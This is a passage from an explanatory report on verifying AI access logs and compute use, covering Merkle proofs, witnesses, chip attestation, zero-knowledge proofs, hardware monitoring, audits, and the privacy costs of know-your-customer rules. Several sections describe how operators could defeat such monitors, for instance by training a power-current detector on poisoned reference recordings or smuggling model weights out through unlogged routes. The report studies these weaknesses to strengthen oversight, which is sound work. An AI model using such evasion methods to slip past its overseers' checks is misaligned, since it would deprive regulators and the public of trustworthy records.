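A consistency proof shows that the keeper has only added entries since the last check. Suppose the regulator noted the root when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The keeper sends h1234, h56 and h78. Hashing h1234 with h56 should give the old root. Hashing h56 with h78 gives h5678, and hashing h1234 with that should give the new root. If both results match the roots, the first six entries are the same as before.

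A tree ordered by time can't give a short proof that an entry is absent. An investigator who asks whether account 3105 appears anywhere else has to read the whole log or trust the keeper's search. The keeper can also change an entry until it gives someone the root that covers it, so a keeper that publishes a root every hour has up to an hour to make changes.

### Why the log needs witnesses

A dishonest keeper could maintain two logs, showing the regulator one without entry 2 and everyone else the complete one. Each log would have valid inclusion and consistency proofs, so neither side would notice the difference unless they compared roots.

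Independent witnesses make this comparison routine. Each witness signs a new root only after checking a consistency proof against the last root it signed, and outsiders accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. If the rule is three out of five, two different versions of the log would need six signatures from five witnesses, so at least one witness would have to sign both. The witnesses see only hashes, not the entries.

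Several designs for AI logs depend on this step. The guarantee against tampering in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) holds only if someone preserves the roots and exports them from the system. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) puts each root on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together, and keeps the log itself private.

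Certificate Transparency, which protects websites, is the working precedent. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. If one issues a false certificate, by mistake or through fraud, a criminal can use it to impersonate the bank. Under Certificate Transparency, the authorities submit certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees, where the bank can look for any it didn't request. According to *Right to History*, the system now protects billions of certificates.

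Two features of Certificate Transparency don't carry over to AI. Anyone can read its logs, but an AI access log contains confidential information, so the public can't search it for suspicious entries. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari also reject a certificate that comes without a log operator's signed promise to record it, which makes an unrecorded certificate nearly useless, whereas an AI model works just as well when nobody records the request.

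A developer could imitate the second feature by programming its servers to withhold each answer until the log returns a receipt. An outsider would still need to know that the servers follow this rule and that no other servers run the model. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) studies a related step, the point at which a system may confirm that it has durably recorded a decision. The paper describes its software as a local evidence mechanism rather than a "transparency ecosystem".

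### Attestation

Witnesses can confirm that the log hasn't changed since the keeper published its root, but the entries may have been false from the start. Attestation helps by identifying the program that wrote them.

An outsider can check which logging program was running if it ran in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that the provider can't look into. Before the program starts, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a secret key from the manufacturer. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of a program both sides have inspected. If both checks pass, the approved logging program was running, rather than a version that skips certain accounts.

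*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) combines this with a Merkle tree, for use by public agencies that assess grant applications with a model. The sealed area produces a signed bundle for each assessment, and the agency adds the bundle to an append-only log. Anyone who has the bundle and the reference data can check that the assessed file was the one the applicant submitted, that the agency used the approved model, scoring criteria and prompt, and that nobody changed the result afterwards.

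For an access log, a similar bundle could show which version of a model answered a request and which account sent it, but it wouldn't identify the person using the account. If the developer ran the same model on a second server outside the sealed area, requests to that server would leave no bundle.

Logging seems to slow systems only modestly. *Right to History* cites a design that put an append-only log into a system's trusted core and slowed it by only about 4%. Ansari examined documents from four major vendors and found that cloud companies already sell sealed environments for general computing, but that none of the vendors offered customers an attestation with a model's answers. Ansari attributes the gap to product decisions rather than missing technology.

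The main weakness, as with location checks, is that an operator who has the chip in its own building may be able to extract the secret key and sign false statements with it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks the sealed areas in current chips are unlikely to keep data confidential against every attack a state could carry out. The outsider also has to trust the manufacturer, which may be hard for a government that suspects the manufacturer of working with a rival.

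### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. For example, the developer could give a regulator the root of its access log and prove that every account that used a restricted model was on an approved list, without revealing the account names. Anyone can check the proof, and a false statement has practically no chance of passing.

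A proof could also show that a particular model produced a particular answer, which would require covering every step of the model's calculation. Researchers have done this for small models, but Ansari estimates that for frontier models it would cost orders of magnitude more than is commercially viable. A proof about a list of accounts should take much less computation, since it involves only hashes and comparisons.

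Zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on the physical security of a chip, which makes them attractive when the parties distrust each other. But they cover only the data the developer included when computing the root. A developer could leave a request out and still produce a valid proof that every included entry obeys the rule.

### Shavit's on-chip records

Much of this research builds on a proposal to record training on the chips themselves. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, wanted governments to be able to check whether a company or another country had broken an agreed limit on training, without seeing its models or data. ("Chinchilla" is a language model from 2022.) The scheme works like this:

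1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software briefly freezes the chip and hashes the part of the model's weights in its memory. The timing is random so that the operator can't swap in harmless weights beforehand.
2. The chip stores the hash in memory that only this software can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspector trusts. In the second case, the chip can't resume work until the server confirms receipt.
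3. The operator keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
4. An inspector collects the hashes from a random sample of chips and asks for the matching transcripts. The two sides then check, without repeating the whole run, that each transcript would have led to those weights.

The scheme assumes that the weights are almost unique to the training run that produced them. If an operator falsely claims that the chips were training a harmless model, it has to find a training history that ends in exactly the recorded weights. Shavit considers it plausible that this would be very hard but doesn't prove it.

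The number of inspections would be large but manageable. Shavit imagines 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and a secret run of 10^25 operations. A developer would need about 1,300 of these chips to finish the run in 30 days. If each chip records its weights once every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of doing so at least once during the run. Inspectors would have to check about 19,000 randomly chosen chips a month, or roughly 232,000 a year, to have a 90% chance of catching the run. If each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Only hashes from after the run has passed the legal limit count as evidence, so the calculation covers runs that reach at least twice the limit.

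Shavit lists several unsolved problems. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. The chip's software must locate the weights in memory, and it can't easily distinguish AI training from other work such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. The scheme also records only training, not the copying or use of a finished model.

### What researchers have built since

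Nobody appears to have built the whole system. A related idea is to put secure meters on chips to count their operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no working prototypes in April 2026. The paper cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the feature. The circuits in one design would take up less than 1% of an H100. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree about whether hardware checks could work between rival states. The most optimistic think mass production is possible in two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

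Other researchers put the measuring equipment outside the chip, where it doesn't depend on the manufacturer or the operator's software. For example, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* compares a chip's declared work with the current it draws, using a detector trained on recordings of permitted work. In an experiment, the detector detected all 188 episodes of training that alternated with the declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

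It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. If that rate held for each of 10,000 chips, inspectors would get about 27,000 false alarms a day. The experiment used a single chip and a very small model.

The experiment also showed how an operator could cheat when inspectors make the reference recordings. Adding a minute and a half of training to a recording of about half an hour was enough to make the detector miss one kind of hidden training completely. The detector raised no extra alarms, so inspectors had no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would need to watch the chip closely while recording, or the detector would learn to treat training as permitted work.

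*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre. The operator stores the data, and the inspector receives only the hashes. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the original data to a secure facility, which checks that the data fits the work the operator declared. If the operator misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them.

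The operator and the inspector don't have to trust the same processor, because an optical splitter sends each of them an identical copy of the light signal. The operator can therefore see exactly what the inspector receives. The device also rewrites unused fields in the data packets and changes their timing, because an operator could otherwise use them to smuggle information out. So far it is only a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. It also relies on somebody guarding the building to make sure there is no second cable. The device would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out over the network, but it wouldn't prevent the training itself.

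### Events that nobody recorded

All of these methods rely on something that somebody recorded or measured. Hashes and signatures can reveal changes to log entries, but they don't cover events that were never recorded, so an incomplete log can pass every cryptographic test.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a way to catch thieves who smuggle a model's weights out of a data centre inside the model's answers. It suggests protecting the record of answers with a Merkle tree, but explicitly assumes that the record includes every answer. An attacker who finds one unlogged route out of the data centre defeats the method without breaking any cryptography.

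Customers could help by checking that the log includes their own requests. If the developer sent a signed receipt for each request, the customer could later demand an inclusion proof, and the developer couldn't deny having received the request. This would expose a developer that dropped entries to hide a data leak, for instance. But it wouldn't help if the customer also wanted to keep the request secret, as an employee misusing an internal model would.

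### Reconciling a log with other evidence

An auditor can look for missing events by comparing the log with records that the log's keeper doesn't control. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. According to the provider's log, customers used 5.4 million of these and the other 1.8 million were idle.

The auditor assumes that a busy chip needs 1.4 kilowatts and an idle one 0.4, including its share of the server and cooling. The expected consumption is

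5,400,000 × 1.4 + 1,800,000 × 0.4 = 8,280,000 kilowatt-hours.

The auditor then collects the other records:

| Record | Who holds it | Expected from the log | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | The provider and its customers | 5.4 million chip-hours | 5.4 million |
| Electricity | The power company | 8.28 million kWh | 9.28 million kWh |
| Data leaving the site | The network company | 300 terabytes | 300.5 terabytes |
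| Busy time on the chips' own counters | The provider | 5.4 million chip-hours | 5.4 million |

The invoices match because a secret job has no customer and so no invoice. The chips' counters also match, but the provider could have falsified the readings. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests having chips sign their own measurements, which would make this row more useful.

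The electricity bill doesn't match. Each supposedly idle hour in which a chip was really busy adds one kilowatt-hour, so the extra million suggests that the log is missing a million chip-hours. That is equivalent to 1,389 chips running all month. At 40% utilisation and 10^15 operations per second, they could have performed

1,000,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.44 × 10^24 operations,

enough to train a fairly large model. But there could be an innocent explanation. The month may have been hot, or the provider may have rerun failed jobs without charging for them or logging them properly. Power use also doesn't show what kind of work the chips did.

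The auditor's estimate of the power needed could be wrong by, say, 5%, or about 414,000 kilowatt-hours. An operator could hide 575 chips within that margin all month.

The extra half terabyte is enough to hold a compressed model with a trillion parameters, but it is just as easy to overlook because it is less than 0.2% of the total. The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose would be more useful here than the total. If the inspector picked 3,200 pieces of the outgoing data at random, there would be a 99.5% chance that at least one came from the unexplained half terabyte, and the operator would have to account for it. This assumes the operator hasn't hidden the model inside traffic that looks legitimate.

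Storing the traffic itself would be impractical at the level of individual chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimates that one tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so inspectors would have to keep random samples.

Besides checking each customer, an auditor needs to compare the log with the site's total capacity. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers report each customer's total compute to the Bureau of Industry and Security or accredited auditors twice a year, with billing and usage records as evidence. This would expose a customer that used more than it declared, but not the secret job in the example, which doesn't belong to any customer in the report. The figure for total capacity is only as reliable as the chip count, which depends on a registry and inspections.

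Matching totals don't prove that the log is truthful either. The operator could have logged a forbidden training run as ordinary inference with the same number of chip-hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a remedy in which a data centre that both sides trust repeats some of the declared jobs. Ideally it reveals only whether the results match, not the model or the data. Finding a data centre that both sides trust could be difficult, because a government may regard the model and data as some of its most closely guarded secrets.

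Reconciliation can detect large jobs missing from the log, but not single requests. A request for help with a cyberattack may occupy only a few chips for seconds, which is less than the margin of error. To be confident that the log contains every request, an outsider has to inspect the system and confirm that no request can reach the model without passing through the logging program.

### How ready the methods are

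Ansari's *Beyond Training* rates 20 methods. Fifteen, including identifying accounts and tracing their requests, use commercial technology already in production. Two, including attestation, would need about two to three years. Another two, including zero-knowledge proofs, need more research, and one is speculative.

The rating means that a vendor sells the underlying technology, not that an outsider can rely on the result. For example, all four vendors keep logs that link requests to accounts, but a regulator who receives such a log still has to trust the vendor.

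Ansari also assessed how well each method would work against different opponents: the model's developer, the organisation that runs it, a user, or someone who retrains it. Thirteen of the 20 methods were adequate against a user with few resources, and three were adequate against a user with the resources of a state. Against a state that runs the model itself, 17 were inadequate, and the other three (attestation, signed records of an agent's actions, and limits on the rate of use) offered only partial protection.

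Most of the methods need the cooperation of whoever runs the servers, and a state with its own data centre can switch those methods off. Even the partial rating for rate limits seems generous. Ansari argues that a state would still have to go through a commercial platform to reach a large market, but a state that wants a model for its own hackers doesn't need a market.

The ratings rest largely on one person's judgement. Ansari compared vendors' documents from May 2026 with the academic literature and chose the more cautious rating when in doubt. The document check relied on keywords rather than a full reading. A second person re-rated seven of the 20 methods for readiness, agreed on five, and rated the other two one step lower. Nobody re-rated how well the methods work against different opponents, which is harder to judge. The conclusion about states is still convincing because it follows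 from who controls the servers, but another rater could easily arrive at different counts.

### What outside auditors would examine

No technical method can establish that a log is complete, so someone has to visit the company, inspect its systems and talk to its staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how independent auditors could do this at the leading AI developers. Unlike internal audit teams, which report to the company's board, these auditors would publish conclusions that outsiders can use.

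The auditors would check the company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practice with its own policies, the law and industry standards. They would look at the whole organisation, including models that only employees use. For this they would need confidential material, such as:

- the inner workings of the models
- records of how the company trained them
- records of how it allocated its computing power
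- minutes and other records of decisions
- interviews with staff.

The allocation records are especially useful for checking an access log, because an auditor can compare them with both power use and the log itself. Interviews can reveal unrecorded practices, for instance that engineers fixing urgent problems sometimes use a server without logging.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to clarify how much an audit can establish. At level 1, the highest reached today, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they see more confidential information and examine the whole company. At level 4, they monitor continuously and can rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the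 next goal for the most advanced developers.

An audit at the levels available now could find that a log is poorly kept or contradicts other records, but it couldn't rule out a competent cover-up. Its conclusions may also be out of date within days or weeks, since companies constantly change their models and software. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions no longer apply.

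They also want auditors to disclose financial ties to the companies, observe a cooling-off period before switching between auditing and working for those companies, and work under standard terms, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient firm. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that already assess AI companies and could gain from more demand for audits. This is a reason to be more skeptical of the paper's case for creating an auditing industry than of its admission that the higher levels aren't yet possible.

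The legal basis for such audits is weak. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the EU, the United States and China have adopted laws or initiatives under which official bodies conduct audits. But these depend on developers reporting on their own systems, which the Board says is no substitute for outside checks. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concluded that the EU AI Act, Biden's revoked executive order and Britain's voluntary approach all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical means of checking them. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but by agreement with the developers rather than under a legal duty.

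According to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessors who see confidential material usually get it through individual contracts, and the developer can influence when they come, what they examine and what they publish. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack also depended on OpenAI's permission.

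## Do such records catch enough wrongdoing to justify the loss of privacy?

A more complete access log reveals more about people who have done nothing wrong. Ansari notes that this matters more for using a model than for training it, because monitoring each request directly affects the sender's privacy. Nobody has measured what AI access logs achieve, so much of the evidence comes from banks, which have reported on their customers for half a century, and from companies that sell synthetic DNA.

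### What supporters can claim

Without a log that links requests to accounts, a developer can refuse a harmful request but can't find out what else the sender has done. Anthropic needed such records to connect thousands of accounts to Chinese laboratories, and police tracing a cyberattack may need them too.

Identity records can also widen access, which seems the best argument for them. A developer that knows nothing about its users can't serve security researchers without also serving criminals. In June 2026 Anthropic had to cut off every user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the first to get Mythos 5 back were organisations it could name.

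The argument from deterrence is weaker. Bank customers do respond to reporting rules, but often by splitting a large deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report, which isn't evidence that the rules deter crime.

Supporters of the US government's 2024 proposal for cloud companies could also say that its most intrusive part, the reports on AI training, was narrow. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) expected the reports to apply at first to only a handful of foreign companies. The proposed identity checks, however, would have applied to every foreign customer.

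### Cato's case against broad KYC

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a detailed argument against broad know-your-customer (KYC) mandates for AI in November 2026. In its example, a company wants to buy access to a lab's model, and the law requires the lab to monitor customers who do cyber-related work. The lab must ask how many of the company's accounts will do such work and what it involves, and it keeps the logs for at least 30 days.

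Cato breaks the reasoning behind KYC into eight premises. It accepts the first, that Americans can generally do business without the government dictating what records they keep, and disputes the other seven.

*Some kinds of transaction carry a higher risk of crime.* Cato replies that "cyber-related" has no clear boundary, since it could include routine software patching. Companies might avoid security work to escape the scrutiny, leaving fewer people working on defence. This is a good objection to a category that broad, but it is less convincing against a specific capability such as writing working exploit code, which Anthropic's classifiers already try to detect.

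*No adequate alternative exists.* Cato wants governments to test heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and better security practices first. Better security would help against any attacker. But penalties only affect people investigators can identify, so heavier penalties would partly depend on the records they are meant to replace.

Cato cites evidence from banking to dispute the claim that knowing more about customers reduces the risk. It also expects labs that face fines for missing a dangerous customer to report every borderline case, which would make the useful reports harder to find.

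A provider may be unable to tell which users are dangerous. Cato imagines a tester working for a rural hospital system and a member of a ransomware gang who type the same prompt, asking a model to map a network's exposed services. The provider can distinguish them only by knowing something about each user, which is also the argument for vetting. Cato replies that the gang member will lie, so a check based on what customers say selects for honesty rather than innocence. Phoning the hospital would expose the lie, but a developer can do that for a few thousand vetted users, not for a billion. The gang could also spread its work over several accounts or use an open-weight model.

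*The provider won't collect more data than it needs, or misuse what it collects.* A lab's files on its cyber customers would show which firms are probing which systems and where the weak points are. Anyone who stole the files would have a list of targets that existed only because the law required it. Cato also expects researchers and journalists to stop asking how attacks work if they know the government might read their questions. Cato gives no data on this, but the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that traffic to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after the 2013 revelations about US surveillance.

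Detecting wrongdoing may not lead to enforcement that serves the public. American subpoenas have little force in many countries, and Cato fears that understaffed agencies would go after start-ups instead of difficult foreign cases. That would favour large companies that can afford the paperwork. Courts can do little about a reseller in China, but a developer can close the reseller's accounts without going to court.

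Even Cato calls KYC sensible when a lab gives a small set of partners early access to its most capable systems. Heim and colleagues favour KYC for the largest compute customers but want to leave individuals and small firms alone. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how far checks should extend beyond a few large or specially trusted customers.

### The legal objection to the 2024 cloud proposal

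In its filing to the Commerce Department, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital-rights group, supported the 2024 proposal's aim but objected to two of its methods.

One objection was that the proposal would have made companies give the government customer records without legal process. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from doing this, with a few exceptions such as emergencies and customer consent. The government generally needs at least a subpoena to demand a name, address or means of payment, and CDT thought IP address records might require a court order. Under the proposal, a cloud company would have had to report such details whenever it learned that a foreign customer was training a certain kind of large model.

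*The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* (Salgado and Litt, 2024) reached the same conclusion. A regulation or executive order can't override a statute, and the emergency-powers law behind the proposal is older and more general than the 1986 Act. Neither writer habitually opposes surveillance. Richard Salgado is a former federal prosecutor who ran Google's dealings with law enforcement for 13 years, and Robert Litt was the top lawyer for the US intelligence chief. They acknowledged that the department might have an answer, but its proposal didn't mention the problem.

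CDT accepted that keeping the records would not in itself break the Act, but objected that companies would collect too much. Americans would have had to show a passport, a green card or possibly a birth certificate to prove that they were citizens or permanent residents. CDT expected many companies to keep copies of these documents, including those of journalists and dissidents, to prove to auditors that they had checked. It asked for a rule requiring companies to destroy the documents promptly after checking them.

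The proposal required companies to keep foreign customers' identity and access records for two years after the account closed or was last active, however low the risk. CDT said this conflicted with data minimisation, the principle of collecting and keeping no more data than a purpose requires. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) added that such stored records attract government demands as well as hackers. Microsoft asked the department to drop data collection it called "burdensome and ineffective" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*).

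According to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2024), the proposal might have let cloud companies avoid the identity checks by running a programme to deter abuse. IST preferred this route but wanted the department to set minimum requirements for such a programme.

Congress could remove the legal obstacle by amending the Act, but that would not reduce the amount of data. Developers also store and process text for the public, so the Act may well protect their customers too. If it does, a regulator that wanted routine reports on who uses a model would need Congress to change the law.

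### What bank reports achieve

American banks file two main kinds of report with FinCEN, a bureau of the US Treasury. They must file a cash report on any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, however innocent the reason, and a suspicious-activity report when something about a customer's behaviour looks wrong. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in that year.

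Investigators never look at most of the cash reports. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by the office that audits the government for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4% of those filed from 2014 to 2023. The Treasury set the $10,000 limit in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. An adjusted limit would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have cut each year's reports by at least 90%.

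The share of suspicious-activity reports that investigators use is uncertain. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed its members in 2018 and found that law enforcement followed up with the bank on a median of 4% of reports. This figure probably understates how many reports investigators use, because they can read a report without contacting the bank.

Investigators use the reports much more often to learn about a suspect than to find one:

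| Measure, fiscal 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| IRS criminal investigations that began with a bank filing | 11.7% |
| IRS criminal investigations whose main subject appeared in a filing | 88.6% |
| FBI organised-crime drug investigations linked to reports | 47.6% |
| FBI complex financial crime investigations linked to reports | 38.8% |
| FBI international terrorism investigations linked to reports | 15.1% |

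Cato uses the first of these figures to argue that the system fails, saying the reports cost $59 billion a year and lead to only 275 tax-agency investigations. Both numbers come from Anthony (2026), *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, and need correcting. Anthony estimated from the average of earlier years that the IRS opened 2,631 criminal investigations in 2025. If 11.7% of them began with a filing, that makes about 308. The figure of 275 covers only those that began with a suspicious-activity report, and it excludes the FBI and every other agency. The $59 billion comes from a study by LexisNexis, which sells compliance services, and covers financial-crime compliance in general.

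Even with those corrections, the cash reports seem to start few new cases for their number. By the same estimate, 21.5 million of them started about 28 IRS investigations, while 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports started 275. A report that a bank filed because something looked wrong was therefore more than 40 times as likely to start an investigation as one filed because of the amount of cash involved. For AI, this suggests that sending a regulator every large customer's records would achieve much less than sending the few that somebody has found suspicious.

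Nobody has a good estimate of how much crime the whole system prevents. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities worldwide seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money flowing through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. That share doesn't measure how much crime was prevented. Banking records can work well when somebody acts quickly. In fiscal 2025, victims of online fraud and their banks reported $362.6 million in losses to FinCEN's rapid-response programme, which got half of it frozen and $95.5 million returned.

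Anthony argues that if the reports mostly help after police already suspect someone, police should get a warrant and ask the bank. But police may not know which bank to ask, whereas FinCEN's database lets 464 agencies search filings from about 335,000 businesses. Another US system leaves the records with the banks. Investigators give FinCEN the names of suspects, and the banks search their own files for matches. In fiscal 2025, these requests covered 6,883 people and companies and produced 64,259 positive responses. A similar arrangement could let police find a suspect's accounts at several AI developers without a central database of users.

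AI records would likely share some problems with bank reporting. Bank customers split transactions to stay under a reporting threshold, firms over-report to protect themselves, and a fixed threshold covers more people over time. As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold for AI compute would probably also cover more people.

Bank reporting is a less reliable guide to the harms and benefits of keeping AI records. A cash report contains a few facts about one payment, but a conversation with a chatbot may contain someone's medical worries or an unpublished invention. A developer also can't take back an answer the way a bank can freeze stolen money. On the other hand, a developer can block a dangerous request before answering it, and there are far fewer developers than banks.

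An official register is also little help in checking what most American companies say about their owners. FinCEN began collecting the names of companies' real owners in early 2024, but in March 2025 it exempted about 99% of the entities that had to report, according to GAO.

### Screening customers who order DNA

Laboratories order synthetic DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want. A malicious customer could try to order parts of a dangerous virus, so many suppliers check orders before filling them. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack explains that his company and others compare the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they look into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack calls this largely an honour system, in which a supplier that skips the checks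 may win the order.

Tests have exposed serious gaps in the screening of DNA orders. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the DNA. The sales were legal, but the result shows that voluntary screening gave little protection against a customer trying to evade it. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

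US guidance was voluntary from 2010. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), Biden's Executive Order 14110 made screening a condition of federal funding, and a Trump order countermanded this in 2025. A new policy followed on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains its main requirements:

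- Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that a federal standards agency has tested.
- They must report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

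The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Researchers who break it can lose their funding and become ineligible for up to five years. It doesn't cover privately funded buyers, although bills in both chambers of Congress would extend screening to them. In June 2026, scientists and former officials called for compulsory screening and record-keeping in an open letter, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

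王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA but warned that a bioterrorist could order many fragments below 50 units from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules leave out machines already in use. Much seems to remain to be done, judging by the field's own goals. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

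DNA screening offers AI developers a useful model, because most customers face a thorough check only if they order something dangerous. The two fields also share a problem, since a customer can split an order among suppliers much as a user can split a harmful task among accounts. But a DNA order is a precise sequence that the supplier can hold for days while it makes inquiries, whereas a prompt can mean many things and the user expects an answer in seconds. DNA orders also reveal much less about a customer's private life than prompts do. And a manufacturer can build a lock into a new DNA synthesizer, but nobody can add one to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

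### Stolen IDs and a court order

Records can harm people whom nobody suspects of anything. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a system that an outside company used for Discord's customer support. The hackers may have obtained images of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which the users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age. CDT's rule on destroying data promptly would have limited the damage. If a company receives 1,000 documents a day, a thief could take 7,000 if the company deletes each after a week, but 730,000 if it keeps them for two years.

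A court can also take away the developer's control over its records. In May 2025, a judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, in case they contained evidence. These included conversations that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but another judge upheld the order in June. The order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI did not store their conversations.

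OpenAI's general duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, so it could go back to deleting them on its usual schedule. It still had to keep what it had already saved for the case. The court then ordered it to give the newspaper and other plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a judge upheld that order in January 2026. A court can therefore override a promise to delete data after 30 days, even in a lawsuit like this one that has nothing to do with dangerous uses of AI.

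### When police can read the logs

OpenAI's published policy requires American police to present a subpoena, court order or warrant to get account details, and a search warrant to get the content of conversations. A provider may also volunteer information in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. US law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material when they find it.

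Outside those cases, the developer has to decide whether a conversation is alarming enough to report. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a user who had described gun violence. Staff considered telling the Canadian police but decided the case did not meet the company's threshold of an imminent and credible risk. In February 2026 the same person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI later said the attacker had opened a second account after the ban, and it relaxed its criteria for contacting the police.

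Both sides can cite this case. The log and the classifier worked, and an identity check might have prevented the second account. But the company had the evidence and misjudged it. Lowering the threshold for reporting users to the police would catch more people like this attacker, but it would also lead police to visit many novelists, because attackers are so rare that even an accurate test flags mostly innocent people.

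The developer's own employees also need limits on what they can read. A sensible rule would let software scan all traffic, let a reviewer open only flagged conversations, and require a second person's approval before anyone connects a conversation to a name. The developer should log each of these steps so that an auditor can check whether an employee has been reading a former partner's chats.

### Ways to record less

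Deleting records soon is the simplest way to protect privacy, though it can also destroy evidence. American police can reduce that risk by asking a provider to preserve one account's records for 90 days while they seek a warrant, and the provider can keep deleting everyone else's.

A provider can also store identity and activity separately. An identity company keeps a list matching names to random numbers, and the developer's log identifies users only by number. A thief would need both sets of records to match every name to its conversations. The protection is weaker if the developer can look up names whenever it likes, as Anthropic can view the ID images that Persona holds for it, and stronger if the identity company releases a name only in response to a warrant. Either way, the log can still reveal who some users are, because people often identify themselves in what they write.

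Aggregate analysis lets staff study use without reading individual conversations. In Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, a model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details, and software groups similar summaries. Staff see a description of a group only if the group is large enough that no single person stands out. This can reveal hundreds of accounts producing the same spam. It doesn't help find a lone attacker, because the minimum group size is meant to hide any one person's conversations.

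### An anonymous credential, step by step

A developer often needs to know only that a user is a real person, is over 18 or has approval for security research. An anonymous credential can prove such a fact and reveal nothing else. For example, a security researcher who wants to use a restricted model could prove she has approval without giving her name.

First she gets the credential:

1. Ines shows her passport and proof of her job to an issuer, such as a professional body.
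2. Her phone creates a secret number k. It sends the issuer a commitment to k, which fixes the number without revealing it.
3. The issuer checks that she doesn't already have a credential. It then signs the commitment together with the statement "approved for security research", an expiry date and a revocation number v. The issuer keeps a note that v belongs to Ines.

Then she presents it:

1. The developer sends her phone a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old reply.
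2. The phone computes a pseudonym for this developer, p = Hash(k ‖ developer's name).
3. The phone sends p with a zero-knowledge proof of four facts: the issuer signed her credential, the credential includes the approval and hasn't expired, p comes from the same k, and v isn't on the list of revoked numbers.
4. The developer checks the proof with the issuer's public key. It learns that an approved researcher is behind p, but it doesn't learn her name, k or v.

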